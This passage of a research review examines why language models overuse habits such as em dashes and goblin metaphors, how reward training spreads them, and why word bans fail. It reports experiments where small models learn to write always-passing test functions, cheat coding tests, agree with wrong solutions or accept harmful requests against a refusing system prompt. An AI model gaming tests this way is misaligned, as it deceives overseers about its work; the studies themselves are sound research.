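The timing is another difficulty for the markdown explanation. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, notes that GPT-3.5 did not overuse em-dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. Markdown was already common in training text by then. The Pile, which Freeburg cites as rich in markdown, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

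Goedecke's proposed explanation is a change in the training text that happened in the right period. AI companies began scanning printed books to get more high-quality prose, and court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. Goedecke suspects that these books were older on average than the pirated ones the companies had used before. He cites a study of English punctuation which found that dashes peaked in about 1860, at 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. If he is right, models are hard to stop from using em dashes because they learned English from books full of them, which is a version of the prediction account.

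The books contain too few em dashes to be the whole cause. A rate of 0.35% is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, a third of GPT-4.1's rate, and books with about 30% more dashes could not by themselves produce a tenfold rise. Even *Moby-Dick*, in which Goedecke reports 1,728 em dashes, has only about 8 per 1,000 words. Web text doesn't make up the difference. OpenWebText, a public collection that imitates the training data of an early OpenAI model, has about 1.6 per 1,000, according to the McGill article.

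However, a model could write like the writers in its training text who use the most em dashes, rather than like the average, and the range in Freeburg's human essays allows for a rate of 10 or more. Something, most obviously tuning, would still have to select that style. Goedecke also raises doubts about the theory. OpenAI may have scanned books earlier than Goedecke assumes, and it is odd that a model would copy nineteenth-century punctuation but little else from that period. Newer models may also have learned the habit from text that older models wrote.

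The remaining explanation is that people liked em dashes. The best evidence for this is an informal remark by Altman, reported in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*. He told the podcast host Theo Von that OpenAI had added more em dashes because users liked them, and said, "Now I think we have too many." He gave no data and didn't say which stage of training was involved. But he heads the company whose model used em dashes at the highest rate in Freeburg's test, and he described a deliberate increase.

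Goedecke tested a more specific version of this idea. OpenAI hired many raters in African countries, and some people think that their English explains ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve". But a collection of Nigerian English had only 22 em dashes per 100,000 words, less than a tenth of the general rate. Goedecke considers it more plausible that em dashes sounded conversational and that raters preferred them for that reason. Freeburg objects that taste alone can't explain why em dashes survive an instruction to avoid markdown more often than other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons. But Freeburg counted only em dashes and markdown features, so the experiment gives no evidence about semicolons.

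Taste, or at least deliberate tuning, is currently the best-supported explanation for the high rates of 2024 and 2025. Old books may have contributed, and the evidence for markdown is weak. All three theories mainly address why the mark is common, and none explains why Claude Opus 4.6 could drop it on request when GPT-4.1 could not.

### The habits of newer models

By the autumn of 2026, the leading models had largely stopped overusing em dashes. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) and two colleagues at the marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as humans did.

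Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an update a few weeks later, added Claude Opus 5.5, which used 99% fewer em dashes than Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives the rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one em dash in 340 words and one in 67,000. Druck told Franzen that the developers had probably targeted well-known habits like this one, but called that a guess.

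Other patterns have taken the em dash's place. Druck calls a word or phrase a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as human writers do, and found around 3,700 tells in Astra. Astra's most distinctive habit is defining things by contrast, as in "a tool for planning rather than a calendar". Druck calls this habit corrective framing and measured it at 12 times the rate of people writing on the same topics. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure covers "rather than", "not just", "not simply" and "does not", so it includes many ordinary sentences. The figure therefore can't show how many of these phrases were unnecessary.

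Claude has related habits. Opus 5 wrote "less like a … and more like" at about 105 times the human rate. In Opus 5.5, Graphite found "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate and "not only about" at 13 times. The em dash almost disappeared between the two versions, but the total number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548.

Habits also change between versions of the same model. Only 45% of the tells that Druck found in Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some of these changes are accidents of training, such as the frequent mentions of goblins that OpenAI investigated in its models. A fixed property of next-token prediction could not easily explain such quick changes in particular phrases, but changes in training text could.

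### Why a high default rate is not disobedience

These studies of newer models measured only what the models do when nobody tells them to stop. Graphite gave every model the same prompt and did not ask any of them to avoid a habit, as Franzen notes. The closest thing to a test is an anecdote from Druck, who told Franzen that asking a model to avoid "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, had been useful in Druck's own writing.

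How often a model uses a prohibited pattern depends on its default rate and how much of that use remains after the prohibition. A pattern that is frequent by default can still be easy to suppress. In Freeburg's second experiment, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar default rates, 11.51 and 8.46 em dashes per 1,000 words. When told to avoid both markdown and em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used em dashes at 34% of its default rate, while Opus used none. If Opus had also kept 34%, it would have produced about 28 em dashes in 10,000 words.

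A model that rarely uses em dashes can also reach zero without following the instruction well. GPT-5.4 reached zero too, but it started at 0.75 per 1,000 words. If it had kept 34% of its original rate, as GPT-4.1 did, it would have produced only two or three em dashes in 10,000 words on average, with about an 8% chance of producing none. If it had kept 18%, as DeepSeek V3 did, the chance of none would have been about 26%. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it follows such instructions.

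The separate effect of "Do not use em dashes" on Opus is unknown, because Freeburg never gave that instruction alone. The instruction about markdown had already reduced Opus to about two em dashes in 10,000 words, so almost none were left for the prohibition to remove. In GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, where many remained, adding the prohibition cut the rate by a further 53% and 67%, respectively.

How often Astra uses a pattern also doesn't show whether it would stop when asked. It uses few em dashes but might still fail to avoid them on request in a conversation already full of them, and it might drop its frequent contrasts if asked. As of 1 October 2026, Wu and colleagues had found few comparable measurements of any kind for the newest models.

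Opus 5.5 now uses em dashes too rarely for a repeat of Freeburg's experiment to work. It uses 0.015 per 1,000 words, so even 100,000 words written without being told to avoid them would contain only one or two. Contrast phrases are a better subject because Astra and Opus 5.5 both still use them often enough for researchers to measure how many remain after a request to stop.

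## OpenAI's investigation of the goblin habit

Outsiders can count a model's favorite phrases, but they can rarely find out which part of its training produced them. OpenAI investigated one such habit in its own models, which increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this to a training reward for a playful personality.

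### How OpenAI traced the habit

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the figures don't show whether "goblin" was common enough for many users to notice. The rise could be from one answer in 100,000 to almost three, or from one in 100 to almost three. Some of it may also reflect a change in what users asked about.

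The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

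OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is a fair argument against a cause that affects all answers equally, but it isn't evidence that a reward caused the habit. The prompt for the nerdy personality could bring out goblins without any reward for them, and people who choose that personality may talk more about games and fantasy.

The audit of the rewards is the strongest step because it compared answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving the answers with these words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it used, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with those answers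 scoring higher in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor either kind of answer and the datasets were independent, the answers with these words would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time.

The audit doesn't show how much higher answers with goblins scored, though under the reward-training formula even a small advantage can have a large effect. It also can't show whether the word itself raised the scores. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again. The habit would grow in either case, but if the playful tone raised the scores, a model penalized only for the word "goblin" could still start overusing other creatures. OpenAI did find that its models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and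 pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared in answers written without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each. It concluded that the habit had transferred from answers written with the prompt to those written without it. This evidence is a correlation over time, and any other part of the training that encouraged playful metaphors would also have raised both rates. OpenAI did not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. Transfer is still the more likely explanation, since the audit had singled out that reward.

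OpenAI also described a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Rewards make a model mention goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers then reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the next model learns the habit by imitating them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it reported no count or comparison with the data for earlier models.

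GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The habit therefore did not require the Nerdy prompt. However, OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. The increase could have come from that reward, the recycled examples or both.

Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This is weak evidence about the cause, because if two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy answers, giving those users ordinary answers would remove most of the mentions without any change to the network. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words, but it reported no results from a model trained after these changes. Because it made both changes together, a later fall in goblin mentions would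 not show which one had worked.

GPT-5.5 was too far along to benefit. When employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. This instruction is the part of the case most like a user's request to stop, but OpenAI did not report how well it worked. OpenAI did publish a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from the model's instructions before starting Codex. Anyone could therefore test the instruction by giving GPT-5.5 the same coding tasks with and without it and counting how often the model mentions creatures.

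### Why a rewarded habit starts slowly

The reward-training formula describes where ideal training ends up, but not how quickly a habit grows along the way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, uses an equation inspired by population genetics to describe that growth. The equation applies to a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training then makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average.

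Let π be the share of answers that contain the habit. Let g be the advantage of those answers over the others, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. Since the group's average counts as zero, answers with the habit average g(1 − π) and the others average −gπ. Training pushes each kind of answer in proportion to its average and to how often it occurs. The habit gains an amount proportional to π × g(1 − π), the alternative loses the same amount, and the difference between them is the change in the habit's log-odds:

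change in log-odds per training step = 2 × k × g × π × (1 − π)

Here k is a constant that depends on the training method. A habit becomes more common if g is positive, becomes rarer if g is negative, and stays at the rate it had after SFT if g is zero.

Because of the factor π(1 − π), a rare habit grows very slowly at first. Its log-odds rise about 250 times more slowly when it appears in 0.1% of answers than when it appears in half of them. If SFT increases its share from 0.1% to 1%, the same reward then raises its log-odds about ten times as fast. A few goblins in the SFT data would therefore make the next round of rewards much more effective, and OpenAI's loop would strengthen the habit more than the number of recycled examples suggests. This could also explain why the habit grew gradually over several versions. OpenAI has not published the rates needed to check either point.

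Reflection estimated k from a single training run and used 318 runs to test a version of the equation that predicts the reward itself. The predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several sampled answers. There is less evidence that the equation works for particular habits. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, it correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards, but the report gives no overall success rate. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce unnecessary markdown and template-heavy answers.

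Developers can estimate g from a few dozen groups of scored answers before reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI might have anticipated the goblin habit this way, if the early answers had mentioned goblins often enough to allow a comparison.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, is also about why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks. This applies only partly to goblin metaphors, which can fit almost any topic but, as far as OpenAI found, earned extra reward under only one prompt.

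An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, describes this kind of spread in a toy model, where a pattern that becomes more common in one training task also becomes more common in others. The effect on other tasks is presumably smaller, and larger for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones. The essay is about models that reason about how to earn reward, and it calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, but the same idea can apply to goblins if Nerdy and ordinary conversations count as two tasks. For a rare word, the same relative rise in both means nearly the same rise in log-odds, so on OpenAI's account, almost the full effect of the Nerdy reward reached conversations where that reward never applied.

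### When a habit spreads beyond its training prompt

OpenAI's report prompted an experiment on why some habits spread in this way and others don't. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences the model's answers under other prompts. In their account, if developers train a habit under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default, they change the default persona too, and the habit spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, the habit appears only under that prompt.

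A preliminary test shows that a trained default can persist despite an instruction against it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. They then used a system prompt to tell it to refuse such requests. The trained model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. In that prompt, the researchers asked for a one-word answer, ACCEPT or REFUSE, so the model had no earlier text of its own to copy.

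The main experiment used 120 fine-tuned models, made by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of four behaviors under each of 15 system prompts. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, agreeing with a user's wrong solution, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The goblin examples came from a model told to play a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin. For example, it mentioned the ancient wisdom of the goblins when asked for the time in Perth.

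The researchers measured how confined each behavior was to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. For example, a behavior that appears in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under others has a gap of 50 percentage points. Before training, they also measured each prompt's distance from the default persona. They gave the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and compared the direction of this average with the direction without a system prompt.

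The farther a prompt was from the default, the more the behavior was confined to that prompt. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. It fell to 0.60 and 0.47 when only the order of the prompts counted. Zhao and colleagues therefore use distance to judge which prompts will confine a behavior better than others, not to predict how far a behavior will spread.

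They next used *activation patching* to find which part of the input each behavior depended on. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at chosen positions in one layer with those from the model before fine-tuning. If the behavior became rarer, those positions had helped produce it. Narrow behaviors depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the marker that opens the assistant's answer. In a model trained to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", patching that marker at layer 16 cut cheating from 72% to 46%. Since the chat template puts the same marker before every answer, a behavior tied to it can appear under any system prompt.

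When Zhao and colleagues trained a goblin habit under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 points, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account well. Something else, possibly training history, must have helped OpenAI's goblin habit spread. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a behavior without a system prompt and then trained it again under a persona prompt. The table shows how often the behavior then appeared under other prompts, averaged over three personas.

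| Behavior | Trained without a system prompt only | Trained under a persona only | Trained both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Agreeing with wrong solutions | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Part of the last column reflects the earlier training, which had already established the behavior everywhere. But persona training after the earlier training also raised the goblin rate under other prompts by more than 20 points, though on its own it produced almost no goblins there. Earlier training on a different behavior could have a similar effect. After goblin training without a system prompt, the gap for agreeing with wrong solutions fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Goblin examples don't teach a model to agree with mistakes, so the earlier training seems to have changed how later training spreads.

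This makes OpenAI's loop more plausible. If recycled examples had already made mentioning goblins part of the model's ordinary behavior, a reward under the Nerdy prompt could have strengthened the habit with or without that prompt. But Zhao and colleagues trained the habit with examples rather than rewards, and used models far smaller than OpenAI's.

The researchers also tested distance more directly by using 8,000 web texts to train the model to respond under the nerdy prompt as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. In later training, the gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for agreeing with wrong solutions and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Distance from the default persona therefore explains little of why goblins stayed tied to that prompt, although goblins were one of the cases that motivated the theory.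 As a control, the researchers trained the model to match two unrelated personas to each other. This hardly changed the distance, but the gap for agreeing with wrong solutions still fell to 16.9 points, so extra training of any kind may account for part of the effect.

### Confining a habit during training

Zhao and colleagues used their theory to design a way to keep a habit from spreading beyond the prompt under which the model learns it. During training, they penalized the model when its answers without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in reward training, but it applies to answers given without a system prompt instead of those given under the prompt used to train the habit.

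The researchers tested the penalty on a goblin habit trained into Llama under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which habits spread easily. Without the penalty, Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 64.0% and 6.1%. The penalty applied only to answers without a system prompt, yet it kept goblins out of most answers under various other prompts. This is good evidence that the spread depends on something those prompts share with the default of having no system prompt.

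One test prompt told the model never to mention the six creatures OpenAI had identified (goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons) unless they were clearly relevant. Zhao and colleagues report only the average over the other prompts, which can't show whether this prohibition worked.

Separate figures are available for a different prohibition, from a reinforcement learning experiment in which Qwen3-4B could earn full marks on a coding problem by writing its own test function that always passed. After ordinary training, the model submitted a wrong solution with such a function in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it to solve problems normally and not "resort to reward hacking". The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the prohibition had no measurable effect. A model of this size may not have recognized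 its trick as reward hacking, in which case it failed to understand the prohibition rather than failing to follow it.

With the new penalty, cheating stayed at or below 0.2% under every prompt tested. Under the training prompt, the model solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. A conventional KL penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but the model solved only 40.7% of the problems.

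Developers would have to apply the new penalty early because it preserves whatever the model already does by default. If the model had learned the goblin habit from its SFT data, the penalty would preserve that too.

### From goblins to other habits

The goblin case is good evidence that a reward can strengthen a habit nobody wanted, and that the habit can appear where the reward never applied. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar problem at Reflection, which trained a model on tasks that sometimes required asking a simulated user for missing information. The model began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. These questions became less common after Reflection lowered the reward for them. This habit had no telltale word like "goblin", so the problem is not limited to odd vocabulary.

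Other habits may be much harder to trace. "Goblin" is a rare word that is easy to search for, and its use was concentrated in one personality with its own reward. Em dashes, however, are common in human writing and appear in answers of every kind. If several rewards each favored them slightly, an audit might not find one that stood out. OpenAI's success with goblins therefore doesn't show how many other habits come from rewards, because investigators are more likely to trace habits that have an unusually clear source.

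Reward doesn't fully explain even the goblin habit. It can reinforce only what a model already writes, and a prompt for a nerdy, playful mentor presumably made fantasy creatures more likely from the start. Once goblins were in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, the model learned them by next-token prediction. Reward and next-token prediction would then explain successive stages of the same habit.

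Nor does the case settle why a habit survives a request to stop, since even a frequent habit can be easy to suppress.

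## Experiments on banning a named word

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found that larger models did worse than smaller ones when a prompt asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending to a story. Those prompts reversed the task but did not ban a particular word, and the models, which included GPT-3, are long out of date.

Later researchers banned specific words and looked at why models still produced them. One possible cause is priming. The instruction "do not say Paris" contains the word "Paris", and a word tends to become more likely once it has appeared in a text. The other is weak suppression, where the ban lowers the word's probability, but not by enough. If priming were the main cause, users would do better not to name the pattern, and reminders that list withdrawn rules could do harm. If weak suppression were the main cause,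 leaving out the name would help less, and developers would need better training or a filter.

### One-word answers

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one expected word, such as the end of an idiom or the name of a capital city. Rana accepted a prompt only if another language model produced the expected word without having seen it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered each prompt in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Sixteen samples per prompt gave 40,000 answers under the ban.

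Rana fitted a curve to these answers that predicts the chance of a violation from P₀, the baseline probability of the banned word:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. If the model would never have used the word without the ban, P₀ is 0, the log-odds of a violation are −2.95, and the probability is about 5%. If it would certainly have used the word, P₀ is 1, the log-odds are −0.19, and the probability is about 45%. The measured rates were similar, at 5% for prompts with a baseline below 0.2 and 44% for those at 0.8 or above.

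The ban therefore worked more often than not, even against a nearly certain answer. At the low end of the curve, the banned word appears in 5% of answers, which is more than expected for a word the model would never have used otherwise. The curve is only approximate there because the lowest group includes baselines of up to 0.2, but in some of those prompts the ban itself made the word likely.

### Weak suppression and priming

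Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the banned word, and as a success otherwise. By this measure, 624 prompts failed and 1,876 succeeded. Among prompts with a baseline of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. At baselines below 0.2, it lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes and raised it by 0.41 in failures.

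Much of this gap follows from the definition of failure. A banned word can be the most likely answer only if its probability is still high, so the failures are bound to be prompts where the ban did little to lower it. The rise at low baselines is also expected, because a word that starts below 0.2 can hardly become the most likely answer without a rise. Rana accepts that the definition explains part of the gap, but treats this rise as a separate finding. The number of these failures is more informative. The ban made the banned word the most likely answer in 62 of the 1,004 prompts with low baselines.

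Averaged over successes and failures, Rana's figures imply that a ban lowered the banned word's probability by about 0.56 when its baseline was at least 0.8, and raised it by slightly less than 0.01 when the baseline was below 0.2. Bans therefore worked against likely words, though often not well enough, and on average did not help against unlikely ones, which had little probability to lose.

Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 16% of all prompts. Some of these rises may be rounding noise, since the same prompt could give slightly different probabilities when run in a different batch. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but the word remained the most likely answer. In the remaining 33%, the probability fell by 0.1 or less.

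By this count, weak suppression explains almost three-quarters of the failures and priming explains the rest. But the boundary between "weak" and "almost none" depends on whether suppression is measured in probability or odds. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 looks small, but it cuts the odds from 99 to 1 to 19 to 1.

The prompts may also have made priming more common than it would be elsewhere. Each banned word was an answer that another model had found fitting, so the ban could act as a hint. For example, one surreal prompt includes "Spawn the oracle at the seam ____ the stairs forget their numbers", where the expected word is "where". A model that was unlikely to choose "where" could pick it up from the instruction not to use it. A ban on em dashes gives no such hint, because an em dash is not the answer to a question.

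Rana also tested whether bans fail because the model attends to "Paris" and overlooks "do not". When choosing its answer, the model gave more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why some bans fail. The first version of the paper lacked this comparison and contained errors in the probability measure and in a test of the network's internal activity. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version, so figures quoted from the original are unreliable.

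### What happens in the last layers

Rana then looked for the point in the network where successes and failures diverge. Rana used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to the numbers at an earlier layer to give a provisional probability for each word. The banned word's provisional probability stayed near zero until about layer 22 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27), with or without a ban.

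The groups then separated. Among prompts with a baseline of at least 0.8, the average final probability of the expected word's first token without the ban was 0.93 in successes and 0.94 in failures. With the ban, it was 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures. Based on these averages, the ban divided the token's odds by about 47 in successes and about 2.5 in failures.

In these late layers, the feed-forward networks raised the banned word's score, while attention in the last few layers lowered it. The contributions at layer 27 under the ban, again for high baselines, were as follows.

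| | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 logits | −1.2 logits |
| Failures | +12.4 logits | −0.8 logits |

Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. With it, most of the difference between successes and failures at this layer came from the feed-forward network, which raised the banned word's score less when the ban worked. The results therefore don't support a simple split in which attention enforces the ban while the feed-forward network keeps promoting the stored association. A feed-forward network processes each position by itself, so attention must already have brought it some information about the ban. The figures cover only the banned word's own score, not the scores of competing words, which affect its probability just as much.

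To test for a causal effect, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts. While the model processed a prompt with a ban, Rana replaced its internal state at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the state from the same prompt without the ban. On prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, patching after layer 25 or earlier raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38.

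The last figure is the ban's total effect, because no layers remain after layer 27 and the replacement has to reproduce the answer without a ban. The earlier figures show that even when the answer position had lost all trace of the ban after layer 25, the last two layers restored most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction again from the prompt.

In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24. This suggests that the ban had primed the word, but the sample overstates how common this is. Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of baseline probability, so about a fifth of the sampled failures had baselines below 0.2, compared with a tenth of all failures. The apparent rise from priming was in place by about layer 24, before most of the suppression in successes, so priming and suppression may be separate processes.

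### Does a ban make the word more likely?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) concludes that bans often backfire. Its title refers to psychology experiments in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Mann and colleagues gave nine models a topic, an instruction not to mention a related word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, then measured the probability that the banned word would come next. In one example, the topic is farm animals, the banned word is "sheep", and the distracting text is about cows and pigs.

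The researchers used three kinds of distractor: text related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, and repetition of the surrounding text. They describe the effect, which they call rebound, as strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the banned word's probability peaked at about 13 bits above the baseline with related text and about 6 bits above it with repetition. Each bit is a doubling, so 13 bits makes the word about 8,000 times as likely.

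The baseline makes these figures hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues compared each probability with the same model's average after the longest 5% of distractors, assuming that the ban would have worn off by then. But the effect of mentioning the word would have faded too. "Sheep" is more likely just after a sentence about sheep than a thousand tokens later, whatever the sentence said about them. An instruction to mention sheep could therefore produce the same "rebound", so the measure can't show whether the ban made the word more likely than it would have been without the ban.

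The speed of the decline also fits this simpler explanation. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the effect fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractor lengths. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that rebound intensifies with longer distractors.

Mann and colleagues included prompts without the ban, matched for length, but their reported rebound results use the long-distractor baseline. Even the matched prompts would not fully isolate the effect of the ban, because removing the ban also removes the mention of the word. A third version that mentioned the word without banning it would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the mention.

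Five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) are base models, so their failure to obey a ban is weak evidence about chat models. The only model with almost no rebound was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI tuned heavily for reasoning. Mann and colleagues suggest that its training on synthetic data or its architecture may be responsible. Tuning alone can't explain the result, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B are also tuned and showed clear effects.

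Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) used better controls in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of each of 136 short writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. The model named the concept, in this case a white bear, in 10% of answers when the prompt didn't mention it, 48% when the prompt asked for it, and 12% when the prompt banned something unrelated. The figure was zero when the prompt banned the concept, whether by name or only by description.

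Going by these figures, a ban makes a word less likely to appear, but the zeros may be misleading. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the banned concept from their analyses of suppression. They don't make clear whether they did this before making this count, which would have guaranteed a result of zero.

Their measurements inside the network don't have this problem. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect each concept from the model's internal activity. The probes generally scored highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and much lower when it didn't mention the concept. A ban keeps the concept active inside the model, but usually no more than an ordinary mention does.

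A banned word can be active inside a model without affecting its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several Claude models to write out a given sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In most of the models, the word was still more active than other unrelated words, but less active than when Lindsey asked them to think about it. In the Claude 3 models, some of this activity lasted to the final layer, where it could affect the choice of words, but in Claude Opus 4.1 it had disappeared by that layer. Newer models may therefore be better at reading a banned word without becoming more likely to write it.

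Very small models seem to be worse at this. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that they were more likely to repeat a failed command if it stayed in the transcript. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the command's text from the effect of learning that it had failed. The text alone accounted for 83% of the increase, and telling the models not to repeat the command did not reduce it. This is stronger evidence of priming than the rebound figures, although repeating a whole command is closer to copying than to mentioning a single banned word.

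### Which layers matter

Mann and colleagues agree with Rana that a ban causes some parts of the network to make the banned word more likely and others to make it less likely, but the two studies place these effects in different layers. Mann and colleagues turned off each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Heads are the parallel units that make up the attention in each of the model's 32 layers. About 27% of the heads made the banned word more likely and 30% made it less likely, but 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17. Heads from layer 20 onwards had little effect, whereas Rana found the decisive changes in the last six of 28 layers.

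Different methods explain some of this. Mann and colleagues tested only attention, while the largest difference Rana found at the last layer was in the feed-forward network. Rana also replaced activity only at the answer position, so the test would miss a middle-layer head that processes the ban at an earlier position. Middle layers could interpret the instruction, and late layers could then apply it to the choice of word.

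Research on ordinary sentences also suggests that negation suppresses words only weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong ending. The models preferred the right ending in only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, compared with over 90% of positive ones. Adding the "not" shifted their preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but the shift was often too small to make them prefer the right ending.

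Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers builds a representation of the negated idea, such as "not an amphibian". Attention in later layers then makes words associated with "amphibian" more likely. When they stopped the later layers from drawing on the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they picked the best starting layer for each model. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller model in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, and also found that the attention heads most involved in negation were in the middle layers (4 to 6 of 12). However, turning these heads off had opposite effects on two sets of sentences.

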